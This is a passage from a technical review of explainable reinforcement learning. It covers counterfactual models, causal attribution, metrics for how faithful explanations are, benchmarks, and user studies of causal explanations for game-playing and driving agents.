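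In the penalty example, the kick to the left missed, so the noise for "miss" exceeded the noise for "goal" by more than log(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. A kick to the right would have scored if the excess was less than log(0.8/0.2), or 1.39. Given the miss, the probability of this is 0.5.

Oberst and Sontag chose this model because it has a property they call *counterfactual stability*. Changing the action can turn the observed outcome into another one only if it multiplies the other outcome's probability by a larger factor than the observed outcome's. Switching from left to right multiplies the probability of a goal by 1.33 and that of a miss by 0.5, so it could have turned a miss into a goal but not a goal into a miss. When there are only two outcomes, stability is enough to determine the answer.

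With more outcomes, stability rules out some strange results. In an example by Oberst and Sontag, an action has four possible outcomes, and the second occurs. The alternative action leaves the second outcome's probability at 0.25, lowers the third's from 0.3 to 0.25 and raises the fourth's from 0.2 to 0.5. One mechanism that fits these probabilities implies that the third outcome would certainly have happened under the alternative action, and another implies the fourth. Stability rules out the third because its probability fell while the observed outcome's stayed the same.

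The assumption is plausible for wind but wrong for the goalkeeper, who sometimes saves a kick to the right when one to the left would have scored. Oberst and Sontag acknowledge that it cannot be tested with data, and they leave open how much the answers depend on the choice of model. Lally and colleagues also found an example in which the Gumbel-max model makes an outcome more likely even though it could have occurred and didn't, which they argue should not happen. In the example, the observed transition led to state 1 but could have led to state 2. From a different starting state, the usual probability of reaching state 2 is 0.6, but the model raises it to 0.65.

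Counterfactuals can help find mistakes even if their probabilities are uncertain. Oberst and Sontag simulated 1,000 patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, and trained a new treatment policy on records that left out blood glucose and diabetes. Two standard evaluation methods rated the new policy above the one that had treated the patients, although it was worse. The average over counterfactual runs was just as misleading. But the individual runs identified the 10% of patients who had died but, according to the model, would have survived under the new policy. One of these cases showed that the policy would have stopped treatment while the patient's glucose was dangerously low. The model predicted a quick recovery because it did not include glucose.

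### Reporting a range

One can report the range of answers that all plausible mechanisms allow, instead of choosing one mechanism. Earlier methods found the limits of this range by searching over every way the noise could work, which is feasible only for tiny problems. In the vacuum world, each value of the noise would have to specify the next state for all 24 combinations of state and action, which gives 8²⁴, or about 5 × 10²¹, possible values. Lally and colleagues proved that short formulas give the same limits.

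To narrow the ranges, they assume stability and a second condition, *counterfactual monotonicity*, under which seeing an outcome cannot make it less likely in the counterfactual case, and not seeing a possible outcome cannot make it more likely. For the penalty, their formulas then give a range of 0.5 to 0.8. They get a range rather than a single value because they apply stability only to the outcome that occurred, the miss. Oberst and Sontag also apply it to the goals that might have occurred, which leaves only 0.5.

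The table shows the average width of the ranges in five test environments. It also shows the returns of two policies that advise what the agent should have done, one based on the ranges and the other on the Gumbel-max model. The returns are averages over 100 recorded runs, under the least favourable mechanism that the two assumptions allow.

| Environment | Width, no assumptions | Width, both assumptions | Worst-case return, ranges | Worst-case return, Gumbel-max |
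|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grid, little randomness | 0.100 | 0.082 | 346 | 304 |
| Grid, much randomness | 0.646 | 0.552 | −81 | −230 |
| Sepsis | 0.140 | 0.138 | 1,660 | −85 |
| Frozen Lake | 0.359 | 0.307 | 37 | 3 |
| Aircraft | 0.190 | 0.180 | −99 | −221 |

The two assumptions narrow the ranges only slightly, and randomness in the environment affects their width much more. The policy based on ranges was designed to do well in the worst case, so its lead there is expected, but the figures show how much the Gumbel-max policy could lose if its mechanism is wrong. The Gumbel-max policy sometimes did better on average, for example at improving on a disastrous sepsis treatment. Computing the ranges was 4 to 251 times faster than using the Gumbel-max method, because that method has to estimate its probabilities by sampling.

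These ranges assume that the ordinary probabilities are known exactly. *Robust Counterfactuals for Markov Decision Processes under Statistical and Causal Uncertainties* (Lally, Kazemi and Paoletti, 2026) extends them to probabilities estimated from limited data. If the robot's success rate were known only to be 55–65% on the left and 75–85% on the right, the range without further assumptions would grow from 0.5–1 to about 0.29–1. The new method also searches for the fewest changes to the agent's actions that would have achieved a chosen return under every model compatible with the data. The result might be that a different dose at one step would have been enough, or that no single change would have reliably helped.

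### Dividing an effect among later decisions

A different action also changes the decisions that come after it. *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making* (Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues, 2024) separates this influence from the action's effect on the environment. In its example, an AI assistant recommends sepsis treatments, which a clinician can override, and the treatment fails. If the clinician had overridden the AI at step 10 and given a drug that raises blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an estimated 82% chance of success.

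To divide up this effect, the program uses a mixed case in which the patient gets the original treatment at step 10, but the clinician and the AI afterwards make the decisions they would have made after the change. The chance of success is then about 37%, so 37 of the 82 points come through later decisions and the other 45 through the patient's condition.

One could instead measure the second part directly, by changing the treatment and keeping all later decisions as they were. The two parts may then not add up to the total, because the benefit of a treatment can depend on what follows it. They did not add up in a test with two delivery robots.

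The program next calculates each agent's share of the part due to later decisions. It uses *agent-specific effects*, which measure how much of an action's effect passes through a chosen group of agents (*Agent-Specific Effects*, 2023). An agent's share is its *Shapley value*, the difference it makes when it joins the group, averaged over every possible order in which the agents could join. In the sepsis example, the AI's responses account for 26.5% of the total effect. Triantafyllou and colleagues suggest that if the clinician couldn't be expected to predict those responses, the clinician should get only the remaining 73.5% of the blame.

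They also examined 8,728 alternative actions that would probably have changed the outcome of failed treatments. The more the clinician trusted the AI, the smaller the clinician's share, and it reached zero when the clinician never overrode a recommendation. In the delivery test, a language model told the robots what to do. After one robot picked up a different object, the language model sent it to a different destination. Surprisingly, the language model's share was still zero, because it could affect the world only through the robots.

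For a single agent, the same split could show how much of the benefit of extra supply depots in Build-Marine came from the depots themselves and how much from the agent's later decisions. But the figures depend on an assumption about noise, similar to the stability assumption. Triantafyllou and colleagues say that such assumptions often fail in practice, and suggest using ranges instead.

### Which facts caused the decision?

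A simple test for a cause is whether the event would have happened without it. This test fails when there is a backup. If either of two switches can keep a lamp on, turning off one changes nothing, although the lamp is on because of the switches. Joseph Halpern and Pearl's definition of an *actual cause* handles such cases by saying, roughly, that a fact is a cause if changing it would change the event once certain other facts are set to suitable values, and if the cause has no unnecessary parts.

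Nashed and colleagues apply this definition to the calculation a planning agent uses to choose an action. The variables are the state features, rewards, transition probabilities and estimated values of future states. Because the calculation involves no chance, repeating it with a different reward shows what the agent would have decided. There is no unknown noise to account for, and the explanation describes the agent's own computation, provided that the agent plans this way.

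Each cause gets a *responsibility score*, which is lower if many other facts must change before the cause makes a difference. In one test, a robot had to reach one of four goals before it broke down. At one point it would have broken down on the direct route to a goal, so it turned left towards a place for repairs. The main cause of this decision was the short time until failure, which scored 0.85, followed by the robot's position, which scored 0.68. In another case, the explanation revealed a badly designed reward. The designers had set a small positive reward for repairs, so the robot planned to repair itself again and again instead of going to the best goals. As a result, only one of the four goal rewards counted as a cause of its choice.

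The results depend on which alternatives one allows. Nashed and colleagues limited rewards to between −100 and 100. In a similar case, the reward for the fourth goal was already 100, and no change within those limits could alter the decision. With a higher limit, that reward might have counted as a cause. Exact analysis also works only for plans of limited length, and large problems need approximations.

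It is harder to define a cause when there are several agents. *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2022) argues that both the simple test and a later version of the Halpern–Pearl definition can pick out counterintuitive causes, because they don't fully account for how one agent's actions depend on another's. It proposes a new definition for such cases.

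### Traffic with many agents

In traffic, a complete causal graph may be too large to build and may keep changing. Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems*, therefore use only a model that can simulate what all the vehicles might do. Their method, CEMA, goes back to a moment before the action in question and simulates 100 possible futures. Suppose a self-driving car changed lanes after another car cut in and slowed down. CEMA explains this in two ways:

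- To find the purpose, it compares the average rewards in simulations with and without the lane change. The largest difference is in the time needed to reach the destination.
- To find the outside causes, it fits a simple statistical model that predicts the lane change from the other vehicles' behaviour. The most important predictors include the other car's slowing down.

In four driving scenarios, CEMA found causes that agreed with experts' explanations. It still found the main causes when Gyevnar and colleagues increased the traffic in one scenario to 20 vehicles, described by 180 features, most of them irrelevant. Its ranking of the causes also changed little with fewer simulations or less accurate predictions of other drivers.

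Gyevnar and colleagues call the simulated futures "counterfactual worlds", but each one draws new chance events. CEMA therefore shows which outcomes tend to accompany a lane change in similar situations. It cannot determine whether the car would have arrived later on this particular trip if it had stayed in its lane.

Comparing average rewards can also mislead if the simulated car reacts to traffic. The car may change lanes mostly when the road ahead is slow, so journeys with a lane change could take longer on average even if every lane change saves time. In the vacuum cleaner's records, the same confounding hid the benefit of sucking. Choosing at random whether the car changes lanes in each simulation, regardless of traffic, would remove this confounding.

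## How is explanation quality measured without human subjects?

Gyevnar and colleagues checked CEMA's explanations against those of experts. In *XRL-Bench*, Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2024) give two reasons for scoring explanations by computer instead: experts are expensive, and people may accept an explanation because it is persuasive. But a bad explanation can score well on nearly all of the many automatic measures.

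### Agreement between surrogate and agent

The most common fidelity score applies to surrogate models. It is the share of tested states in which the surrogate picks the agent's action:

F = (states where surrogate and agent choose the same action) / (all tested states)

*ReShap* (Qian, Guo and Zhao, 2026) uses this formula, and the task-prediction scores of Madumal and colleagues and of CausalXRL are closely related to it.

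Suppose an agent waits in 900 of 1,000 states and acts in the other 100. A surrogate that always waits scores 90%, although it misses every decision to act. One remedy is to calculate agreement separately for each action and average the results, which gives (100% + 0%)/2 = 50%. Another is Cohen's kappa, a standard statistic that corrects for chance:

κ = (F − C) / (1 − C)

C is the agreement expected if the surrogate chose each action as often as it does now but ignored the state. For the surrogate that always waits, F and C are both 0.9, so κ is 0.

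This problem affects published results. In Ms. Pac-Man, one of Qian and colleagues' agents took the same action at every step, so every surrogate matched it trivially. In XRL-Bench's data for the game Flappy Bird, the agent does nothing about ten times as often as it flaps, so a surrogate that never flapped would score about 91%. *xSRL* (Shefin, Le and colleagues, 2025) summarises agents as graphs over groups of states. Some of its agents switch between one policy for the task and another for safety. For one such agent, the graph predicted which policy would act with 94.7% accuracy, but the task policy made most of the decisions anyway. It predicted the agent's actions with only 31.7% accuracy.

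A surrogate can also score highly while making rare but serious mistakes. Suppose the 1,000 states come from ten episodes of 100 steps each, and each episode depends on one decisive step. A surrogate that is wrong only at those ten steps scores 99% but fails every episode. One alternative is to weight each state by how much a wrong action there would reduce the return. If a mistake reduces the return by 100 at a decisive step and by 0.1 elsewhere, the surrogate's weighted agreement is 99/1,099, or about 9%. These weights are reliable only if the estimates of return are accurate.

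Another way to find such mistakes is to let the surrogate choose the actions and measure its return. Qian and colleagues did this in Lunar Lander with two surrogates of the same agent. A decision tree agreed with the agent in 78% of states and earned 45.6% of its return, while logistic regression agreed in 73% and earned 198.4%. They therefore treat return as the main measure and agreement as secondary. That makes sense for someone who wants to replace the agent with a readable policy, but a surrogate that earns twice the agent's return is also a poor explanation of how the agent behaves.

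### Disturbing what the explanation calls important

If an explanation says that certain moments decided an episode, one can disturb the agent at those moments and measure the loss:

loss = average return without the disturbance − average return with it

Cheng, Yu and Xing (2025) describe a common test of fidelity in *A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning*. Researchers may, for instance, force random actions at the supposedly critical steps, or disturb the supposedly unimportant ones, which should make little difference.

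A large loss means little unless it is compared with the loss from disturbing randomly chosen steps. Suppose an agent normally earns 100 points, and random actions at ten "critical" steps reduce this to 40. If random actions at ten randomly chosen steps reduce it to 45, the explanation accounts for only 5 of the 60 lost points. A good explanation can also fail this test, because disturbing the step at which the agent scored may not lower its total if it has a second chance to score later.

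XRL-Bench applies the same idea to the features of a state. It ranks the features by the importance an explanation gives them, replaces some with zeros, and counts how often the agent's action stays the same. This count should be low when the important features are zeroed (a score called AIM) and high when the unimportant ones are (AUM). Two other scores, PGI and PGU, add a little random noise to the important or unimportant features and measure the average change in the network's output, |f(x) − f(x′)|. PGI should be high and PGU low. The table gives the scores of three feature-ranking methods in Lunar Lander.

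| Method | AIM (lower is better) | AUM (higher is better) | PGI (higher is better) | PGU (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabularSHAP | 0.116 | 0.693 | 5.258 | 4.895 |
| DeepSHAP | 0.188 | 0.663 | 5.988 | 4.321 |
| TabularLIME | 0.323 | 0.472 | 6.179 | 3.755 |

The order for zeros is the reverse of the order for noise. Xiong and colleagues, who developed TabularSHAP, attribute its weaker results with noise to the uncertainty that noise introduces. TabularSHAP may also miss how the agent's network responds to small changes, because it explains a set of decision trees fitted to the agent's actions, not the network itself.

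Such disagreements can arise even when the measurements are correct. *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) proves that three established measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. Two of the measures are *sufficiency*, the drop in the model's score when only the chosen inputs remain, and *comprehensiveness*, the drop when those inputs are removed. A good explanation has low sufficiency and high comprehensiveness.

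For example, suppose a car brakes with probability 0.5 if its camera or radar detects an obstacle, and a wet road adds 0.2. The road is wet and both sensors detect an obstacle, so the probability is 0.7.

| Explanation | Probability with this input alone | Sufficiency | Probability without this input | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera | 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0 |
| Wet road | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.2 |

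The camera is the better explanation by sufficiency, but the wet road is better by comprehensiveness because the radar makes the camera dispensable. Someone who wants to know what would have been enough to make the car brake needs sufficiency, while someone who wants to know what would have made braking less likely needs comprehensiveness. Shanklin and colleagues likewise argue that the purpose of the explanation has to justify the choice of measure.

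### Disturbed states that never occur

Replacing a feature with zero creates a different, possibly impossible state more than it removes information. In Lunar Lander, a height of zero puts the craft level with the landing pad. If its speed and leg sensors keep their old values, it may be falling fast at ground level with neither leg touching anything. In Build-Marine, setting the number of supply depots to zero would leave barracks that the agent could not have built without them.

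Changing a feature can produce states that the agent's network never learned to handle, where its output can be almost arbitrary. The feature may then appear important even if the agent hardly uses it in normal play. Random actions can similarly take the agent into unfamiliar states, and the measured loss then includes the effect of its inability to recover.

Qian and colleagues avoid impossible states when they calculate feature importance. They average the agent's choices over states that it visits and that share the visible features, instead of filling hidden features with zeros. However, this method can give credit to a feature that the policy ignores. In Build-Marine, game time and the number of depots rise together. If a policy looked only at depots, knowing the time would still help to predict its action, so game time could get credit for the decision.

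It is safer to make changes that the rules of the environment allow, such as starting a game with extra depots. Artificial environments can help show which changes stay within the agent's experience. Pleiss, Schmidt and Schiffer (2026) built tasks with known optimal policies and exact limits on the states in *Synthetic Monitoring Environments for Reinforcement Learning*, so a researcher can test an agent inside or outside its training range. They used the tasks to evaluate agents, but a researcher testing explanations could use the same limits to check whether the disturbed states stay within that range.

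### Checking a causal model against the environment

When the true causal graph is known, one can count the arrows a method gets right:

precision = correct arrows / arrows drawn
recall = correct arrows / true arrows

Precision and recall are more informative than overall accuracy. In Yu and colleagues' artificial environment, a graph with no arrows would be 74% accurate but have zero recall, and a graph with every arrow would have perfect recall but only 26% precision.

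A learned graph can have good precision and recall and still produce poor causal chains, because one missing arrow breaks every chain that passes through it. To evaluate explanations, one could instead count how many true paths from an action to a reward appear in the learned graph.

Prediction error can be measured without knowing the graph. The program starts from a recorded state, simulates h steps with the recorded actions, and compares the result with what happened:

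Eₕ = average distance between the predicted and actual states after h steps

One-step error, E₁, can be very low for a useless model. da Costa Cunha, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying Causal Reinforcement Learning*, report a correlation of 0.9997 between predicted and actual next states in Cart Pole, and conclude that their model supports reliable counterfactual reasoning. But the cart's position changes by only 0.02 times its velocity at each step. If position and velocity are independent and have the same variance, a model that predicts no change in position achieves a correlation of 0.9998 for that variable. Velocities change faster, so predicting no change would work less well for them. Scoring the predicted *changes* would remove this advantage. The test should also include actions that the agent rarely takes, since counterfactual questions are often about those.

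A model's errors are easier to detect over many steps. In the experiment by Orujlu and colleagues, replacing the learned arrows with random ones harmed predictions far more ten steps ahead than one step ahead. But when events are random, the worse model can have the lower error. Suppose an object moves to −1 or +1 with equal probability. A model that always predicts 0, where the object never goes, has a mean squared error of 1. A perfect simulation that picks −1 or +1 at random is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so its mean squared error is 2. In such cases, it is better to compare the predicted probabilities with how often each outcome occurs.

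### Stability and size

Similar situations should usually have similar explanations. XRL-Bench measures this with *relative input stability*:

RIS = the largest value, over states near x, of (relative change in the explanation) / (relative change in the state)

Lower scores are better, and an explanation that never changes gets a perfect score of zero. But a correct explanation may have to change suddenly. In Ball in Cup, for instance, moving the cup starts to affect the ball when the string tightens. Measuring relative change can also exaggerate trivial differences, since a rise in a feature's importance from 0.001 to 0.01 counts as a 900% change.

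Da Costa Cunha and colleagues report that their causal explanations varied 82% less across nearby states, the average of a 96% reduction in Cart Pole and a 68% reduction in Lunar Lander. However, they compared them only with random attribution. Numbers drawn evenly between 0 and 1 have a variance of 1/12, or 0.083, and the random attributions had variances of 0.076 and 0.074. The result therefore shows little more than that the explanations were not random. Always naming the pole's angle as the only important feature would have reduced the variance by 100%. (The survey also describes its baseline as giving all features uniform importance, but equal weights would not vary at all.)

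The comparison doesn't test the value of causal structure either. The "structural causal model" in this experiment is a neural network that predicts the next state from the whole current state and the action, which makes it a dense model. Each feature's importance comes from the network's derivatives, so it describes the environment rather than the agent's reasons. A sparse causal graph or a saliency map of the agent's policy would be a more useful baseline.

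Researchers often use size as a substitute for readability. They count the arrows in a graph or the nodes in a tree, or measure a program's length and running time, as Kohler and colleagues did. Size means little unless accuracy is reported with it, because the smallest graph is one with no arrows. The count also depends on the choice of variables. Combining the six quantities in Build-Marine into one "economy" variable would leave a single arrow from the economy to itself, and nobody could use that graph to explain why depots lead to marines.

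### Using the explanation to improve the agent

If an explanation correctly identifies an agent's weak points, it should help to fix them, so better explanations should lead to better agents after further training. In one procedure that Cheng and colleagues describe, a program identifies critical steps, resets the environment to those states and continues training from there.

The result depends on the training procedure as well as the explanation. Training only from critical states can cause overfitting, so a good explanation may produce a worse agent. Later work therefore mixed these states with ordinary starting states. A bad explanation may also appear useful because training from more varied starting states helps by itself. Training from the same number of randomly chosen states would control for this.

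Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating RL Explainability Methods by How Much They Help Fix Bugs*, propose a broader test called EvalXRL. They plan to give a language-model programmer a deliberately broken agent and one explanation method, then measure how well the repaired agent performs:

repair score = (repaired − broken) / (healthy − broken)

Each term is the agent's performance, and the main version of the score is limited to between 0 and 1. One planned fault is a discount factor of 0.3 instead of 0.99. At 0.3, a treasure worth 10 that is five steps away has a discounted value of 0.024, less than the 0.3 for a treasure worth 1 that is one step away. The agent therefore chooses small treasures nearby over larger ones farther away.

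The programmer might notice the odd discount factor in the code without any explanation, so the benchmark subtracts the score of a programmer who doesn't get one. Suppose the broken agent earns 20 and a healthy one earns 100. If repairs reach 80 with the explanation and 70 without it, the programmers score 0.75 and 0.625, and the explanation scores the difference, 0.125. The score of another programmer, who receives a plain description of the fault, gives a rough upper limit.

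Rachum and colleagues expect some explanations to make repairs worse by drawing attention to a real symptom that isn't the cause. They also warn that a method's score will depend on how well its documentation is written, and that an explanation that helps a language model may not help a person. They had not published any results when they proposed the benchmark in August 2026.

### Do shared benchmarks test long causal chains?

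XRL-Bench has six game environments, including Lunar Lander, Breakout and a commercial basketball game, but it evaluates only explanations that rate how important each feature is to the current action. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents via Inductive Logic Programming* (2026) notes that recent evaluation frameworks mostly suit feature-importance explanations of static models, and introduces measures for policies written as logical rules.

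CRAFTER-XAI-Bench, from *Towards Faithful Agentic XAI* (Kim, Mun and colleagues, 2026), is the closest benchmark to a test of longer explanations. It uses Crafter, an open-world survival game, and three agents with different priorities: one seeks diamonds, one hoards items and one avoids attacking monsters. Ten of the benchmark's 41 scenarios ask about the agent's plans. A language model reads each explanation and writes five predictions of how the agent would act, each for a specific change to the game state. A program then makes the changes, runs the agent and counts the correct predictions.

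Explanations from an ordinary language model scored 0.99 for fluency but only 0.14 for faithfulness to the agent's behaviour. Kim and colleagues' method, which tests its claims on the agent before presenting them, scored 0.46 for faithfulness, compared with 0.20 for the strongest baseline. Their method probably benefits from using the same kind of state edit that the benchmark uses for scoring. An explanation can also score well on faithfulness by making a few simple claims that are easy to confirm, so Kim and colleagues advise reading the faithfulness score alongside a separate informativeness score.

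Even for the questions about plans, the tests cover only single actions. If the explanation is that the agent will gather wood, build a table and then make a pickaxe, the benchmark checks what the agent does next in edited states. It doesn't check whether the three steps happen in that order or whether each makes the next possible. EvalXRL would reward a useful account of distant consequences without checking each causal link in it. None of these benchmarks scores a causal chain over a long horizon.

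A benchmark for explanations that use causal chains would need an environment with known equations and rewards that arrive after many steps. It could score the links in a chain, the predicted time and size of the reward, and the predicted result of a different action. Yu and colleagues used an artificial environment with known equations, but they scored individual arrows in the causal graph rather than whole chains.

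### Matching the measure to the claim

| What the explanation describes | Suitable measures | Useful comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| The environment | Recovery of a known graph; prediction error after one step and many steps | A graph with no arrows; a model that predicts no change |
| The agent's behaviour | Action agreement weighted by consequences; loss of reward after disturbing critical states; predicted actions in edited states | Always predicting the most common action; disturbing random states |
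| The agent's computation | Effects of changing the network's internal activity | Random internal changes of the same size |

Masking features tests an agent's behaviour, though it can also rule out some explanations of how the network computes its actions. If changing an input never changes the action, that input cannot be a reason for the action. But masking can't show how the network arrives at its response, so a claim about a plan inside the network needs an experiment like the one Bush and colleagues ran on the Sokoban agent.

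Stability, size and improvement after retraining don't show that an explanation is faithful to any of the three, but they can help in choosing between explanations that have already passed a suitable test. A causal chain that runs through the agent's later actions describes both the environment and the agent's behaviour, so it needs a test of each.

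## Do causal explanations help people understand agents?

Automatic measures don't test whether an explanation helps the person who has to use it. User studies can, but Towers and colleagues cite a survey of 74 papers on explaining reinforcement-learning agents in which only 16 included one. At least three studies have tested explanations from causal graphs on people. The results are mostly positive, but the effects are modest or the samples small.

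### Predicting a StarCraft II agent

Madumal and colleagues recruited 120 people online and split them into four groups of 30. Everyone watched five short clips of the StarCraft II agent playing. One group saw only the clips. The other groups could ask why the agent took an action, or why it didn't take another, and received a written answer with a diagram. The "relevant variables" group learned which variable an action was likely to increase. The causal group got the minimal explanations, which give the action's immediate effect and the goal. The detailed causal group's graph also included the low-level actions that make up each of the agent's actions.

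Each person then watched eight new clips and predicted the agent's next action. A correct answer earned 2 points, "I don't know" earned 1 and a wrong answer earned 0. The number of correct predictions in the table comes from a second analysis, in which "I don't know" also earned 0.

| Group | Mean score out of 16 | Correct predictions out of 8 | p-value against no explanation | p-value against relevant variables |
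|---|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | 10.90 | 5.45 | 0.006 | 0.034 |
| Detailed causal | 10.20 | 5.05 | 0.097 | 0.316 |
| Relevant variables | 8.97 | 4.47 | 0.930 | – |
| No explanation | 8.53 | 4.24 | – | – |

(The paper's text swaps the causal group's two p-values. The ones here are from its results table.)

The causal explanations led to about 1.2 more correct predictions out of eight. The confidence interval for the difference in scores is 0.5 to 4.3 points, so the true benefit could be anywhere from a quarter of a question to about two questions.

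The comparison with the relevant-variables group is more informative because both groups received explanations. People who were told only an action's immediate effect did hardly better than people who got no explanation. The causal group was also told what the action was for, and did significantly better. But the answers it received to "why not" questions were contrastive too, so the study can't separate the benefits of the causal chain, the goal and the contrast. Adding detail to the graph didn't help, although the difference between the two causal groups could easily be due to chance.

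Madumal and colleagues found no correlation in the causal group between asking more questions and scoring higher. One might expect such a correlation if the explanations caused the improvement, but people may have learned enough from the first few answers, or the most confused people may have asked the most questions.

The causal group rated its explanations as more complete, sufficient and satisfying than the relevant-variables group rated theirs. Although the causal group predicted the agent better, its ratings on the statement about *understanding* did not differ significantly from those of either baseline. The group also didn't trust the agent significantly more. Madumal and colleagues suggest that trust may need more interaction, or that the agent may not be a trustworthy player. If it isn't, an explanation that made people trust it more would have misled them.

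The two ways of scoring imply that people chose "I don't know" only about six times in 960 answers. Someone who always chose it would have scored 8, only half a point less than the average for the group without explanations.

### A second test, with a later action added

The follow-up paper, *Distal Explanations for Model-free Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, tested 90 people in three scenarios made with StarCraft II. In the first, the agent fights an enemy, as before. In the second, it rescues a missing unit, and in the third, it works with the person on a series of buildings that eventually produces an elite unit. Each person saw all three scenarios, each with a different kind of explanation. The pairings varied so that 30 people saw each one, and each of them answered four questions. The table shows the percentage of correct answers.

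| Scenario | Question | No explanation | Causal | Distal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fighting an enemy | What will the agent do next? | 38% | 53% | 60% |
| Rescue | What will the agent do next? | 62% | 71% | 80% |
| Building together | What would you do next? | 46% | 50% | 81% |

(The paper also gives the causal figure for the first scenario as 50%, but only 53% fits its test statistics.)

In every scenario, the *distal* explanations, which add a later action, worked better than giving no explanation. They worked significantly better than the plain causal explanations only when the person and the agent were building together.

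The plain causal explanations did less well than in the first study. They had a significant advantage over no explanation only in the fighting scenario, and even there the significance depended on the test. A test that treated all 120 answers as independent gave p = 0.019, but each person supplied four of those answers, and a test on people's scores gave p = 0.056. The advantage was 15 percentage points in the fighting scenario, the same as in the first study, and 9 and 4 points in the other two. The fighting result therefore looks like a real but moderate effect that 30 people per group can barely detect.

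The large gain from distal explanations in the third scenario has at least two possible causes besides a better understanding of the agent. To choose well, a person had to know which building makes the next one possible, and an explanation of the form "this enables that" may have taught them the building order, which is a fact about the environment rather than the agent. The distal explanations also took their reasons from a decision tree fitted to the agent's choices, while the causal ones used the earlier equations, so the two differed in more than the added action.

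In this scenario, people's ratings agreed with their results. About 41% of ratings for distal explanations were the highest possible, compared with about 20% for causal ones. In the rescue scenario, neither the ratings nor the results differed significantly.

### Eight experts and a learned graph

An expert drew the causal graphs in both of these studies. CausalXRL instead learns its graphs from recorded games. Zhang and colleagues tested these graphs on eight people with long experience of strategy games, who each answered multiple-choice questions about MicroRTS under two conditions. In one, they had the local causal graph for the current moment. In the other, they could look back at earlier moments of the game and see SHAP values, which estimate how much each feature contributed to a prediction. They got 8 out of 8 questions right with the graph and 4 out of 8 without it.

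Zhang and colleagues call this evidence exploratory and say they did not design the study for statistical comparisons. If each expert answered one question under each condition, four did better with the graph and none did worse. A split that one-sided would happen by chance, in one direction or the other, one time in eight.

The questions also favoured the graph. One asked which type of the agent's units would be affected first if the enemy built more heavy units. An arrow from the enemy's heavy units nearly gives the answer, so the question partly tests whether people can read the graph. Even that was hard for one expert, who saw a pair of negative arrows between heavy and ranged units as a trade-off rather than a contradiction only after the experimenter explained them.

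The experts gave the local graphs an average of 4.63 out of 5 for helping them understand the agents. The global graph got 4.50 on the same question but only 3.75 for containing enough information. Its arrows don't show the strength or sign of each effect, and one expert wanted at least a general idea of whether effects were positive or negative.

### Which question tests which horizon?

These studies mostly asked about the agent's next action, although the main attraction of a causal chain is that it reaches further ahead. Gyevnar and Towers (2025), in *Objective Metrics for Human-Subjects Evaluation in Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, argue that researchers rely too much on people's opinions of explanations and should measure what people can do with them. They describe several measures, which cover different horizons:

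| Measure | What people must do | Horizon | Main difficulties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Next action | Predict the agent's next action or actions | One step, or a few | May be easy to guess; reveals little about long plans |
| Sub-goal | Say what the agent is trying to achieve in the near future | A handful of actions | No agreed definition of a sub-goal, so researchers may have to label them by hand |
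| Goal | Pick the agent's overall goal from a list | The whole episode | Needs several agents trained with different rewards |
| Counterfactual policy | Say what would have to be different for the agent to act differently | The current decision | Finding the smallest sufficient change takes a lot of computation |
| Team performance | Complete a task with the agent | The whole task | A team may do well without using the explanation |

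For teams, Gyevnar and Towers also propose counting conflicts, such as two players blocking each other's way or attempting the same job. Response time is easy to record alongside any of these measures, but it is very noisy.

An explanation must not contain the answer to the test question. Asking people to predict an agent's next action or identify its goal is meaningless if the explanation already states it. Complete causal chains reveal the goal because they always end in a reward. For the Build-Marine agent, the explanation "to produce more marines" would reveal the answer to a question about its goal.

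Asking people to predict the agent's sub-goals would be a better test of causal-chain explanations. For example, a person could read why the agent built supply depots on one occasion, then watch a new situation and predict what the agent will try to build over the next few steps. None of the three causal-graph studies scored people on this directly, although one CausalXRL question asked for a two-step plan.

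### Identifying the agent's goal

Towers and colleagues ran the goal test with 100 people. They trained four agents to play Ms. Pac-Man, rewarding one for eating dots, one for eating energy pills and ghosts, one for surviving, and one for losing a life as quickly as possible. People saw a moment from a game and an explanation of the agent's behaviour, then had to pick the agent's goal from the four. Random guessing would be right 25% of the time. Each person answered four questions with each of four kinds of explanation.

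The table also shows how often people said they were confident or very confident in an answer, how often those answers were correct, and how much people felt the explanations helped them understand the goal.

| Explanation | Correct | Confident answers | Correct when confident | Self-rated understanding, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Video of a similar episode | 53.0% | 68% | 57% | 3.56 |
| Expected rewards, step by step | 34.9% | 45% | 37% | 3.01 |
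| Sentence describing the next action | 28.7% | 55% | 28% | 3.50 |
| Saliency map | 22.5% | 47% | 24% | 3.23 |

Only the videos worked for all four goals. With the lists of expected rewards, accuracy was high for one goal, losing a life, at 50.5%. The agent with that goal was the only one with negative rewards, so people could recognise it from the minus signs. Accuracy on the other three goals averaged about 30%. With the saliency maps, the most common answer was wrong for every goal, which suggests that the parts of the screen people think matter for a given goal differ from the parts the networks use.

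The two methods that explain the future did better than the two that explain only the next action, which fits the idea that people need to know about consequences to recognise a goal. But the video may have worked mainly because it let people watch the agent play. Comparing it with a randomly chosen clip of the same agent would have shown how much the search for a similar situation contributed.

Towers and colleagues found no correlation between accuracy and self-rated understanding for any of the four methods. People rated their understanding almost the same with the sentence describing the next action as with the video, although their accuracy was 24 points lower with the sentence. The lists of rewards ranked second in accuracy but last in the ratings. Confidence somewhat indicated accuracy for the videos, but people's confident answers with the next-action sentences or the saliency maps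 were right about as often as guesses.

The survey may have caused some of the confusion, since several people said they hadn't understood the instructions or the explanations, and there were no attention checks after the opening questions. Even so, high ratings alone can't establish that an explanation works, and that includes the experts' high ratings of CausalXRL. The StarCraft II study found the opposite mismatch, as participants made better predictions but didn't rate their own understanding significantly higher.

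None of the four methods used a causal graph, so the study did not test whether people could recognise an agent's goal from one. A fair test would have to hide the end of each causal chain, for example by showing people only the first few links and asking which of several rewards the agent is working towards.

### Do contrasts and counterfactuals help?

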